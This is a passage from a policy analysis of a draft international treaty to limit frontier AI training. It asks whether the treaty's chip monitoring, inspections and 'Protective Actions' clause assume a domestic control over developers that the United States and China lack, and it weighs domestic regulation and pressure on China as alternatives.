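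These clauses have still had an effect, since many countries would probably never have written a law on chemical weapons if the convention had not required one. But the clauses work slowly, and they work best when a government has no strong reason to protect the companies concerned.

### Whether the treaty assumes the control it is meant to create

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on compulsory reporting, sales records, police investigations and penalties to find chips and stop illegal training. A government would need all of these to carry out the treaty, and if it had them, it could already regulate its developers. Of the five links between a promise and a developer, the draft provides a very clear commitment and a detailed plan for learning what developers do. It requires states to have legal authority and the power to compel, but it cannot give them either.

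The treaty could do more to address a lack of political will, because inspections would give Washington some evidence that Chinese developers were also under control. The technical body would also add capacity by providing specialists and shared methods. But the United States would have to approve the treaty and pass the laws it requires before receiving any of this help.

Some American critics worry about the opposite imbalance. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that American companies would largely obey such rules because courts enforce them, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* also gives a low rating to China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety. Inspections are the natural answer because they do not depend on trust, but an inspector who found an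 illegal training run in Hangzhou might not be able to tell whether Beijing had ordered it, ignored it or never known about it.

That uncertainty could be dangerous, because Article XII allows a member to take "Protective Actions" against "a State or other actor" whose forbidden work appears aimed at superintelligence. Another clause presumes that aim whenever an unauthorised developer exceeds the training limits. The actions should begin with sanctions and similar measures, but as a last resort they include sabotage and military strikes, and the other members agree not to retaliate. A company's secret project could therefore expose its country to attack even if the government had honestly tried to prevent the project. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to believe either would accept a strike on its territory because a treaty required it to.

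The best reply to the charge of circularity is that the treaty needs less control than it seems to. AI chips are few and traceable, so a government could monitor a handful of chip suppliers and the owners of large data centres rather than every programmer. Washington already has years of practice in restricting where Nvidia may sell. This reply is convincing for clusters of 10,000 chips, fairly convincing for 1,000 and unconvincing for 17, and the treaty's limits are low enough that small clusters matter. A less ambitious treaty, with a limit of 10²⁶ operations, would depend much less on finding small clusters, but it would also allow most of the development that Scher and colleagues want to stop.

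Another reply is that domestic regulation can come first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* describes a sequence in which companies notify their government of large training runs, strengthen their security, open their data centres to audits and eventually need permission to release a model. Companies that refuse would lose access to large quantities of advanced chips. An international agency could later harmonise and monitor the national systems. This avoids the circle because each government would build up control for its own reasons, and the treaty would only link the national systems. However, the paper dates from September 2024, and Trump has since revoked the rule on reporting large training runs, so the United States is now further from the first step.

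The last reply is that Washington can press China into a deal. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) hoped that the two countries would jointly back a single laboratory. Their approach was tougher by October 2026. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not accept an agreement to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both sides.

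Scher and colleagues' premise about China is plausible. Amodei's September plan for a slowdown also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips, and Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Chinese experts saw little difference between the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who did not, because they believed both wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). The draft treaty addresses this objection better than Amodei's plan because it sets the same limits for both countries. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among its disadvantages.

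Pressure is less certain to work. Washington could use tariffs, but ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* warned that its policy of repeatedly pausing them was losing credibility as leverage, and the United States needs Chinese minerals and magnets. Chips are a better tool because China cannot yet make enough good ones. But a threat to withhold them would bring Beijing to an agreement only if Beijing believed that signing would restore the supply. If Beijing thought Washington wanted to hold China back regardless, it would do better to build its own chips faster.

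As with the fentanyl tariffs, a threat might produce new Chinese rules without much evidence that anyone enforces them. It would also do nothing to make the United States meet its own obligations. Just before the September summit, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, considered a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely. Some of the obstacles are American. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China’s AI Is the New Missile Gap*, thinks Americans overestimate what China could do if the United States paced its own development. If so, Washington could begin to regulate its developers without waiting for a treaty. If Congress and the president will not do that, China has little reason to believe that they would enforce a treaty.
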